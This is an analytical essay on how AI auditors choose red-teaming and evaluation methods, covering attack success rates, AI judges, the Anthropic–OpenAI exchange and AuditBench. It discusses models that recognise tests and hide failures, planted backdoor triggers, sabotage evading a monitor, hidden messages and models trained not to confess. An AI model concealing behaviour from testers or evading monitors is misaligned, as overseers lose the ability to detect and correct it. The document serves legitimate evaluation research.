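In the first section's invented example, method A finds a failure with probability 0.7 if it has structure 1 and 0.1 if it has structure 2 or 3. Suppose past models had 300 failures, 100 of each structure, and testers used only A. They would find about 70 failures of structure 1 and 10 each of structures 2 and 3. An auditor who treats this record as a fair sample would conclude that 78% of failures have structure 1. She would then expect A to find the next failure with probability 0.57 and B to find it with probability 0.17, when the true probability is 0.3 for both. If she uses A again,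 her own findings will add to the bias.

She could correct the record by dividing each count by the chance that A finds a failure of that structure. In the example, 70/0.7 and 10/0.1 both give 100. But she would have to know the detection probabilities, and the correction fails for a structure that A never finds, because a count of zero is then consistent with any number of failures. User reports come from outside this testing, so they can reveal some of what testers missed, although they favour failures that people notice and bother to report. It is hard to say how large the bias is for real models, because measuring it would require a list of the failures that nobody found.

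Concealment is a harder problem because the formula from the previous section assumes that the probabilities P(f) do not depend on the tester's method. Wolpert's derivation starts with the probability of f given the method, then drops the condition on the method. This is reasonable when the function does not react to the person searching it. For example, the distances between a salesman's cities stay the same whichever algorithm he runs. But the assumption fails for a model that recognises a test and behaves well during it. One can keep f fixed by treating the signs of a test as part of the prompt, but then the failures are among the prompts that the tester doesn't send.

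*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) states the general consequence. If a model can infer that it is being evaluated, a harmful model and a safe one can behave identically in every test and differently in deployment, so test behaviour alone cannot rule out the harmful one. Kaur adds that evidence from different sources then no longer accumulates. If the model adopts a single strategy once it suspects a test, the tester observes the model only through that strategy, and all her sources together can reveal no more than the strategy does.

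How bad this gets depends on who knows the trigger. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested in hardly any snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. A tester who knows where the owner lives can fix this by testing in snow. Srivastava then considers triggers scattered randomly over the inputs, so that every new query has the same small chance of hitting one, however the tester uses earlier replies. If that chance is one in a million, 100,000 queries have at most a 10% chance of finding a trigger. Real users would rarely hit such triggers either. A trigger can almost never appear in testing yet be common in use only if someone or something in deployment has information that the tester lacks, such as a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no tester with realistic computing power and only black-box access could then reliably tell the model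 from a safe one.

The proof shows that such a model can exist, but it does not estimate how likely ordinary training is to produce one. A model that recognizes tests only by their artificial tone hides its behavior much less securely, and a tester may be able to expose that behavior with realistic scenarios.

### Planning for the worst case

If the average case is a poor guide to a model that works against its testers, an alternative is to plan for the worst case. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) does this when designing training methods, looking for one where nobody can tell a plausible story of how it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a method, tries to think of a story in which it fails, and then repairs or replaces the method. He argues that thinking of one such story is often easier than working out how a method behaves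 in practice, and that a method that survives the worst case should also work for future systems that nobody can yet describe. He put the chance of finding such a method at 25–50% and named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns.

Christiano limits his worst case by dropping any story that contradicts something he knows about the world. He dropped one in which an AI simulated all the physics around it, including the computer it was running on. A commenter asked what counts as plausible, since the policy becomes paranoia if the standard is too loose and ordinary planning if it is too strict. Christiano replied that there is a spectrum and that he saw no need for a firm line.

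An auditor can use the first half of this procedure. For each method she is considering, she can try to think of a plausible failure that it would miss, then look for another method that would catch it. She is less able to use the second half, in which Christiano redesigns the training method after finding a story in which it fails, because she has to test the model she was given.

She also needs to know when this much pessimism makes sense. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, separates several reasons for it that people tend to confuse. The strongest applies when something is optimising against you. If an AI with bad aims proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden tricks, it will look for a trick that all ten miss, so it doesn't help that most possible actions are harmless. The reasoning is different when bad outcomes are merely common among the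 models that training could produce. If half of those models were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half, because training doesn't select for bad ones. On this view, an auditor should use worst-case reasoning about a model that may be concealing something, and ordinary probabilities about a failure that arose by accident.

In the discussion below that post, David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher, remarked that the no-free-lunch theorems make worst-case problems too easy. Any search method that avoids repeats may reach the failures last, so all such methods are equally good in the worst case, and brute-force search is already optimal. But brute-force search is useless in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10^100 prompts of just 20 tokens. Another commenter objected that people want an acceptable result, and that the best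 worst-case result is usually unacceptable. The two agreed that guaranteeing an acceptable result in the worst case is harder than achieving one on average, and typically impossible in machine learning.

The discussion also produced some intermediate options. One is to assume the worst about one aspect of the problem and make ordinary statistical assumptions about the rest. For example, an auditor might assume that the model detects every artificial conversation, but that its failures otherwise cluster by topic. The commenter who suggested this had tried a version of it in his own research and found it too brittle. Another option is to judge a method by how well it does in all but the worst few per cent of cases. The auditor then doesn't have to plan around cryptographic secrets, but she has to decide which cases to give up on.

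### What each kind of ignorance leaves open

An auditor who knows the kind of failure but not its trigger has the most information to use. She can score replies, and she can rank her methods on the assumption that related prompts fail together. Once she finds a first failure, she can easily check that assumption by trying 20 variations of the prompt and counting how many fail. Until then, she has to rely on evidence from similar models, and the ranking may be useless if the trigger is so specific that related prompts don't fail.

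If a tester doesn't know what kind of failure she is looking for, she has no scoring rule, and without one there is no function f for the theorems to describe. Her choice of a judge or a catalogue of behaviours may then matter more than her choice of search method. She can defend a ranking of methods by listing the kinds of failure she considers likely, as long as she remembers that earlier methods shaped her ideas of what is likely.

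When a model may be concealing its failure, an evaluator's ranking of methods depends on what she thinks it can conceal. If she thinks the model recognises tests but its internals still carry traces of the behaviour, she should put white-box methods ahead of further conversations. The theorems neither support nor undermine that belief, so the evidence for it must come from experiments on models known to conceal something.

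In all three situations, the theorems rule out a ranking that rests on no assumptions, but not one that rests on stated assumptions. For example, a tester can reasonably start with long conversations because the last two models failed there and this one had similar training. A colleague who knows that the training changed can dispute that reason.

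## How developers, institutes and auditors choose methods now

Testers have no agreed standard to cite when defending their choice of method. At a CSET workshop in December 2024, participants from universities, government and industry acknowledged that red teaming had no best practices. CSET suggested that a standards body such as NIST, the US institute for measurement and standards, collect and publish some.

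Without a standard, testers tend to list the threats that worry them, settle what access they will have to the model, and choose tools that work with that access, roughly in that order. If they still have a choice, they usually favour the method with the highest published success rate.

Developers describe some of these choices in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is a recent example, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) summarises the safety results. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) published its own half on the same day.

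| Tester and target | Main methods | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 | Ability tests in chosen risk areas, single- and multi-turn harmful requests, tests of the model as an agent, an automated behavioural audit, outside testers | Its own safety policies name the main risk areas; it calls the audit its most comprehensive alignment test |
| Bowman and colleagues on four OpenAI models | Two investigator agents, hand-built scenarios, sabotage tasks | Such tests may catch behaviour that ordinary pre-release testing misses; the team wanted to use in-house tools with few changes |
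| OpenAI on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Tests of conflicting instructions, resistance to misuse, false statements and scheming | New testers may find gaps that a developer misses; the team used in-house tests with few changes |

These reasons explain what a method is for or why it was convenient, but not how likely it is to find a failure compared with the alternatives.

### Listing the threats

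An exercise usually starts from a threat model, which describes the AI system, the weaknesses that matter and the circumstances in which they could cause harm. In a survey of red-teaming tools, CSET calls the threat model the core design feature of the exercise, because it determines which tests are allowed and what counts as a harmful output. One of its examples is an office assistant that can read and send a company's email. The tester has to play an attacker, who hides instructions in a message to make the assistant send out private data. Another example is a general chatbot that gives false legal information to someone with no legal training. In this case, the tester has to play an ordinary user and find somebody who can recognize the legal errors.

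CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. If the bank is worried about burglars, it gives the testers rope and lockpicks. If it is worried about someone persuading an employee to open the vault, it gives them personnel files. Lockpicks would hinder the second kind of attempt, since the employee might notice them. A bank that tests for the wrong threat can pass the test and still lose its money.

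Anthropic's list of risks to assess comes largely from its policies, which include chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. A written policy makes the list public and keeps it stable between models, but it can lag behind events. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, it announced broader alignment tests for Opus 5.5, which now included long tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. These additions are sensible, but the behaviour that prompted them came to light in tests meant to measure hacking ability.

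The CSET workshop produced a few ideas for finding failures that a list leaves out. One is to list the few things the model may do and look for any other behavior. That could work for a model that books train tickets, but hardly for a general assistant. Another is to test the whole product, including the search engine or other services that exchange data with the model, because some failures arise only from the interaction. CSET also suggests releasing a model to a small group of users first and telling the red team how those users behave.

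Listing a threat is of limited use if nobody says what result would cross the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's system card of November 2026, quotes a biology exercise in which expert teams worked with the new model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for helping with novel weapons. The blogger agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed its conclusion, and he doubted that the method would catch a real jump in ability in advance. Someone who gave more weight to the 15 days than to the low feasibility scores could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same results.

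### Settling the level of access

In the 2025 exchange, the two companies made several testing choices for reasons unrelated to where failures were likely. Both used the public interface that programs use to send text to a model, with some external safety filters relaxed. Bowman and colleagues left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the interface their tools supported best. They also left out all evaluations that rely on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI dropped its tests of developer messages (instructions from whoever builds a product on the model) because the two companies structure these messages differently.

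The remaining access also affected the results. Bowman and colleagues ran OpenAI's models in a text-only set-up that Anthropic had built and tuned for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by claiming to use a tool and then ending their turn without doing so. A model that makes such errors may also fail at harmful actions that require tools, so the set-up could make it look safer than it is.

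Something similar happened with the sabotage tasks, in which a model must complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own infrastructure, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns and so made them less capable overall. Neither company claimed that its results supported precise comparisons between the two model families.

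A developer testing its own model has many more options. Anthropic's May 2026 system card lists reports from early staff users, automated monitoring of internal use, a review of the training data, an automated audit and a live bug bounty, in which outsiders earn money for finding weaknesses. Few outside auditors could arrange the first three.

Auditors with access to a model's internals can also run tests that are impossible through chat alone. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with a model recognising that it is being tested. The model then cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful system prompts, while most other results barely changed. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model might help with misuse more often in real use than in tests.

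Developers sometimes use white-box tools to help explain failures that behavioural tests have already exposed, rather than to search for new ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic lists its study of the model's internals as a follow-up to cases of deception by omission found in other tests. When the tools are used in this order, a failure that never shows up in behaviour may get less attention.

Testers also have to decide which version of the model to test. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies to its products. It ran one test, a simulated covert influence campaign, on a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Such a variant is good for measuring what a model can do, because refusals don't get in the way, but the results are weak evidence of what a customer could get from the finished product. CSET suggests testing both the guarded and unguarded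 versions and comparing them. If an auditor can get only one, the choice depends on whether she wants to measure the model's abilities or its defences.

Outside evaluators can also end up testing a different version of a model from the one released. METR tested several of Anthropic's 2026 models, including Opus 5.5. For Mythos 5.2, according to the same blogger's commentary, it received an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Using a more capable version is cautious when testing for dangerous abilities. It is less clear whether an early version behaves better or worse than the released one, because further training can remove some failures and introduce others.

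### Taking the tools at hand

CSET's survey covers 23 tools, of which 18 can run tests directly against a model and five only help testers, for example by generating prompts. It places the 18 on a spectrum from convenience to flexibility. Benchmark-style tools package a fixed set of prompts with a ready-made procedure. NVIDIA's Garak mostly tests for prompt injection, manipulating a model into disregarding its earlier instructions. The static prompts in such tools may not show how a model behaves as a conversation changes.

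Harnesses, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, are at the other end. A harness provides the software for running tests, and the red team supplies the data and writes code for anything unusual. This gives a skilled team much more freedom, but a team that can't write code is limited to what the tool's developers built in, which reflects their ideas about which threats matter.

The choice of tool also determines what its user can check afterwards. Some tools keep a full log of prompts and replies, while others report only a single number. Over half of the surveyed tools could use another AI model as the judge. CSET found no tool that explicitly provided for human scoring, and no documentation of how reliable the AI judges were.

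The 2025 exchange shows how the choice of tool can change the ranking of models. Bowman and colleagues used two investigator agents, both based on Claude. One worked through 250 seed prompts in long conversations of 32 or 80 turns, and on most measures o3 did as well as the Claude models or better. The other received a short, open-ended instruction to look for concerning behaviour. It ran 50 investigations per model, each made up of many brief conversations and lasting about half an hour. It mainly found pretexts that got models to help with misuse, and on these o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

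Bowman and colleagues call their set of 250 seeds "fairly arbitrary" and warn that the absolute scores are not meaningful. They reported no scores for strategic deception and self-preservation, because the agent had trouble setting up the complicated scenarios meant to test them and the judge had trouble following what happened. The most labour-intensive tool in the exercise therefore could not measure two of the failures that a model has most reason to conceal.

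A tool's results also depend on which models it was developed on. OpenAI replayed conversations in which human testers had persuaded particular OpenAI models to break a system instruction. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did very well on them, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the examples targeted its own models. The test shows that those conversations work less well on Claude, but not what the same testers would have found by talking to Claude themselves. Anthropic's hand-built scenarios had the opposite slant, because its researchers had designed them around Claude's known problems. The researchers had to change the scenarios to run them on o3 and o4-mini, so the figures for those models aren't comparable with the rest.

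Anthropic relies heavily on an automated behavioural audit for its newer models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, reports 2,300 sessions per model, two for each of about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. If that is right, the audit depends on those scenarios much as Petri depends on its seed instructions.

Opus 5.5 achieved the best audit scores of any model so far, but in separate tests as a coding and computer-use agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In single-turn tests, it did slightly worse than its predecessor, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, it did worse on surveillance and influence operations but better on biological weapons. Anthropic knows about these differences because it ran several kinds of test, whereas an auditor with two weeks and one budget would probably have seen only one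 of them.

### How the wording of instructions steers testers

After choosing the threat, the access and the tool, somebody still has to write the tester's instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied how much these instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found 13 ways in which the instructions differed. Some asked testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a specific risk and listed its subcategories. The instructions for two exercises could have almost nothing in common even when both tested the same system for the same class of harm.

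They then ran an experiment in which a language model rewrote the instructions from each of five real exercises for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, giving 45 sets of instructions. The low level names only the kind of harm, the medium level names a subtype, and the high level adds one specific harm. The same attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each set and refined them with the same automatic procedure. The researchers used the prompts on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable data. An AI judge scored every reply out of ten and counted six or more as a success.

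| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Low, medium or high level of detail about the harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without worked examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without explicit definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The effect of more detail varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. More detail steadily lowered the success rate for physical harm and harm to autonomy. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the medium level and then rose to 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, naming a more specific physical harm cut the rate from 13.9% to about 5%, probably because the model's refusals are strongest for that type of harm.

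Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change of target model multiplies the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies them by about 1.24. Starting from an overall success rate of about 17%, those changes would raise it to about 21% and 20% respectively. The kind of harm therefore matters nearly as much as the target model, though this comparison is rough because it covers only five targets and three kinds of harm. Both effects are modest, and the full statistical model explains only about 10% of the variation.

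The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the results for detail. The researchers controlled the level of detail, but whether a text had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from, so other differences between the originals could explain the gap. All the main results come from an AI attacker, although the five originals were written for people. The patterns also appeared when the researchers used a proprietary frontier model as the attacker, and when they used it as the target.

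Auditors should be careful about turning this into advice. A vague instruction may succeed more often because it lets the attacker drift towards milder or less guarded harms, and the success rate combines harms of very different severity. For an auditor looking for one particular failure, the instruction with the highest rate could be the wrong choice. Feffer and colleagues' recommendation to publish the instructions with the results, or at least describe them, is easier to accept, because readers of a report that lists few psychological harms need to know whether anybody asked the testers to look for them.

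### When success rates can rank methods

Testers still choosing between several methods often turn to published attack success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when such rates support the claim that one method is better. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the harmful requests that matter, the conditions of the attack, and the true standard for success. Testers can use two rates to rank two methods if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the reported rates measure them accurately (measurement validity).

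They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A higher survival rate on the new drug wouldn't show that it was better, and adding more patients wouldn't help, because the two rates measure different things.

They find the same mistake in a well-known comparison on Llama 2 13B, an old open model, by a team led by a different Huang from the one behind the multi-turn study. The team's new method had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an established rival. For each harmful request, the team took one reply using the rival method but 392 using its own, eight under each of 49 settings, and sent the most promising of those to the judge.

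The effect of retries is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a request works one time in a hundred (p = 0.01) and is tried 392 times (K = 392), the probability that every attempt fails is 0.99^392, or about 0.02. The request will therefore count as a success about 98% of the time.

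| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.5% | almost 100% |

Retries can reverse the ranking of two methods as well as inflate their scores. Suppose method A always works on 20% of requests and never on the rest, while method B has a 1% chance of working on each attempt at any request. With one attempt per request, A scores 20% and B scores 1%. With 392 attempts, A still scores 20%, but B scores 98%. Both comparisons are valid, but the first matters more if the concern is an ordinary user who asks once, and the second if it is a determined attacker with a script. It is a mistake to compare the methods after giving one a single attempt and the other 392.

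Chouldechova and colleagues checked how much of the original result came from retries. Using two small Llama 2 models, they collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. A single reply succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose as the settings made the model's wording more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. They suggest giving the older method 392 attempts too, to make the comparison fairer.

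One study measured what a tester could achieve with retries alone. On Llama 2 7B, it repeated each of 160 plain requests 50 times with highly random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 specialised methods reached 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a new method that reports its best result from 50 attempts should beat 50 plain repetitions.

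A comparison can also mislead when its test requests aren't clearly harmful. Chu and colleagues' set of supposedly harmful requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps, though no company's rules could reasonably be read as forbidding a model to answer it. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the set's ten requests about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A method that scores 80% in that category may therefore be eliciting mostly acceptable replies.

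### Judges that make different mistakes on different methods

Suppose now that two methods get the same number of attempts on the same well-chosen requests. The judge can still put them in the wrong order. If a method truly succeeds in a share α of cases, its expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of true successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as successes. Both can differ between methods, because different methods draw out different kinds of reply.

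In an invented example, an auditor runs two methods on 1,000 requests each. Method A really succeeds 400 times and method B 300 times.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 400 | 300 |
| True successes the judge recognises | 260 (65%) | 270 (90%) |
| Harmless replies the judge wrongly flags | 30 of 600 (5%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| Measured successes | 290 | 410 |
| Correct verdicts | 830 | 830 |

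Method A is ten percentage points better than method B, but the judge's measurements make it look twelve points worse. The judge is right 83% of the time on both methods, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. The auditor needs people to label a sample of replies from each method separately, so that she can estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for each. She can then calculate the true rate, α, for each method: α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). This gives (0.29 − 0.05) / 0.60 = 0.40 for A and (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.30 for B.

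Automatic judges make more mistakes on some real models than on others. OpenAI tested resistance to misuse with 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, and the Claude models did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini. When its researchers read the replies, they concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic judge, which tended to mark a reply as harmful when the model redirected a request tactfully instead of refusing flatly. The Claude models did this more often. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remained clearly weaker even allowing for such errors, so large differences can still be visible with a poor judge. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge errors also unfairly favor some attack methods. Prompts containing strings of nonsense may confuse the target model into rambling replies that judges mistake for compliance.

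Retries increase the effect of a judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, and one flag among 392 replies counts as a success, then a model that never misbehaves will show a 98% success rate (1 − 0.99^392). A method that reports its best of several hundred attempts therefore needs a judge with a far lower false-positive rate than a method that takes one reply.

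None of this matters much to an auditor who only wants to know whether a failure exists, because one harmful reply that she has read and confirmed is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude this use of red teaming from their criticism, and Bowman and colleagues recommend treating their hand-built scenarios the same way. But the auditor still has to choose a method before she finds that reply. Published success rates are a weak guide for her because most cover only requests already known to be harmful. Anyone who schedules tests by past success rates has the same problem.

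### Comparing human and automated testers

Comparisons between people and automated tools have all of these problems at once. Of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, some set time limits, from thirty minutes to two weeks of work, and others allowed a fixed number of queries. An exercise that compares people with AI testers also compares two sets of instructions. Instructions for people usually open with an objective, may suggest topics, and often include rules about what not to do, while those for AI testers tend to assign a role and prescribe a format. AI testers are also often told that no ethical constraints apply.

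Methods also differ in what counts as an attempt. A person may spend an hour on one conversation, while an automated tool sends thousands of variations of a single idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human team holds 300 conversations and gets harmful replies in 12 of them, a rate of 4%, revealing eight different weaknesses. A tool that costs the same sends 100,000 prompts and gets 5,000 harmful replies, a rate of 5%, but these come from only three weaknesses. The tool has a higher success rate and gets more harmful replies, but an auditor looking for unknown failures would prefer the human team because it found more weaknesses.

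It is also harder to predict how well an automated tester will perform. CSET notes that an organiser can judge a person by education, experience and reputation, which are noisy but useful signals. An AI model's apparent knowledge of a field is a poorer guide to its performance there. CSET adds that generative models struggle with the creativity that red teaming needs, though this may already be too harsh a judgement of newer models.

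A fairer comparison would give both testers the same target, goals and funding, and would count distinct failures. It would also hide from the judge which tester produced each reply, much as Bowman and colleagues hid the models' names from theirs. Researchers could still learn how many failures both testers missed only by using a model whose failures they already knew, for instance because they had planted them.

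## Comparing methods on models with planted failures

To plant a failure, researchers choose a harmful behaviour and train a model to show it. They then give the model to auditors who don't know the behaviour, and count how often the auditors correctly identify it with each method.

A fair comparison needs varied planted failures, since a method may happen to suit one of them. The models must not disclose their failures when asked, or a direct question would outperform every other method. Equal budgets and blind scoring matter as much here as when comparing people with automated tools. Tool developers should also set aside some models that they don't use during development, as a held-out test.

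### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues follow most of this procedure in AuditBench. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours. Some of these, unlike flattery, appear only in a particular setting. One model gives only positive feedback to users from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when it believes it is generating training data.

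They planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trains the model on 3,000 chats in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of these models readily admitted their behaviour. To train them not to, the researchers used an automated questioner to extract confessions, had another model rewrite the replies to remove them, and trained the models on the rewritten replies in one of two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, the model only learns to copy the rewritten replies. With Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), it also learns from the original confessions as examples to avoid, which makes its concealment harder to break. The benchmark has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting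 them and two ways of training against confession. At its first release in March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this step and about 2% after KTO. For models trained on transcripts, the rate fell from about 9% to about 1%.

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must list ten guesses, and a language model decides whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The auditor investigates each of the 56 target models 16 times in each configuration, which makes 56 × 13 × 16 = 11,648 investigations.

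The agent has the same 25,000-token budget with each tool, but the budget counts only what the agent writes, not what the tools return. A single call to some tools returns 100 replies from the target, and Petri had already run about 318 conversations with each model before the agent started reading. An auditor who pays for every query would have to include these costs and might rank the tools differently.

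Sheshadri and colleagues also did not fully separate building their tools from testing them. They tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the overall averages appear to include those 12. One of their main examples uses one of those 12, a document-trained model that opposes AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in one run out of 16 by chatting, and in eight when it also had a list of features from a sparse autoencoder. The example shows that the tool can help, but it is weaker evidence that the tool would help with a model its builders have never seen.

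### What the tools added

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the tester writes the opening words of the target's reply. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and runs them all. Without the second model, the three techniques add nothing to plain chat.

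The best tool's 58.0% success rate averages very different results. On document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after supervised training against confession and in 82.6% after KTO. Since the four groups are the same size, its average on transcript-trained models must be about 31%. Text completion suits a model that learned its behaviour from documents because it has the model produce more text of the same kind.

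The hardest models to audit were trained on transcripts and then with KTO. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than no tool, and none improved on the default agent by more than 2.1 percentage points. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with supervised training against confession. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by an average of 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for transcript-trained ones.

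How a model learned its failure matters about as much as the choice of tool. The success rate averaged over tools is 51.3% in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest, a gap of 29 points. The best tool's success rate is 22.5 points higher than the default's.

An auditor who thinks her model resembles one of these four groups, but doesn't know which, could sensibly choose scaffolded text completion. It gains more than 40 points on the easiest group, and its advantage mostly disappears on the hardest, so she has a lot to gain and probably little to lose. In this respect it is something like method D in the first section's example. She would need permission to send the model raw text, though, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't offer.

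Scaffolded user sampling can reveal the trigger for a failure that nobody has described. The default agent rarely discovers that a model favours Anthropic's researchers, because it has no reason to claim to be one. The tool makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invents users who say they work at Anthropic. The agent then tries out users from different companies and sees that the model treats them differently. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both after supervised training against confession. This behaviour was not among the six used for tuning.

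### When the ranking of two tools changes

Petri's transcripts made the agent slightly worse overall but much better at finding one of the behaviours.

| Planted behaviour | Chat only | Chat and Petri's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information when users might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

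Suppose the auditor can run only one of the two configurations and knows that the failure is one of these two behaviours. Let p be her probability that it is the first. Compared with the other configuration, Petri succeeds in 24 more runs out of 64 if the failure is the first behaviour and 23 fewer if it is the second. She should therefore use Petri when 24p > 23(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.49. Even weak evidence from an earlier model could change which configuration she should choose. If she has heard that the previous version gave in to insistent users, she has a good reason to pick the tool with the lower overall score.

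The overall ranking is also less firm than it looks from the 896 runs per tool, because the benchmark has only 14 behaviours. Repeating a run 16 times shows how a tool does on that model, but it doesn't add behaviours. Petri trails by 4.6 points on average, or about 64 points summed over the 14 behaviours, but it leads by 37.5 points on the first behaviour in the table. If Sheshadri and colleagues had included two more behaviours with that result, Petri would have come out slightly ahead, by about 35.0% to 34.4%.

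Averaging over the 14 behaviours therefore assumes a prior probability of one in 14 for each, though nobody claims that real failures occur in those proportions. An auditor who picks the tool at the top of the table accepts that prior. She would do better to weight the results for each behaviour by how likely she thinks it is. The two configurations also catch different failures, which matters more when she can run both.

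Petri's low average is partly due to how the researchers used it. They ran its first version with 106 default seeds, which mostly give the model opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and none of the 14 behaviours closely resembles that. An auditor who writes her own seeds might get quite different results.

### Why useful evidence may not help the agent

Some tools produce good evidence that the agent then fails to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They noticed it because they also tested each tool without an agent. In one test, a language model reads everything the tool produced and makes ten guesses. In another, a language model that knows the answer judges whether each output would point an auditor towards it. Tools that did well on these tests often did little to help the agent.

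Part of the reason is that agents don't use their tools enough. Agents given plain text completion never called it in two thirds of runs. The scaffolded version reliably exposes certain behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the plain version found those behaviours only about 15% of the time. Agents also tended to use prefilling to start the target's response with words it would probably have said anyway. Scaffolding helps because it takes these decisions away from the agent.

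Noisy tools also distract agents from things they would otherwise do well. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent did. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raises. Steering towards honesty often makes a model claim misbehaviour it doesn't have, and the agent then follows the false lead. On the easiest group of models, Petri lowered the agent's performance by about 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by about 11.

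The third cause is that recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than thinking of the answer. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which were close to the answer, but agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Another model gets more and more excited as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described exactly this, but agents mistook it for flattery.

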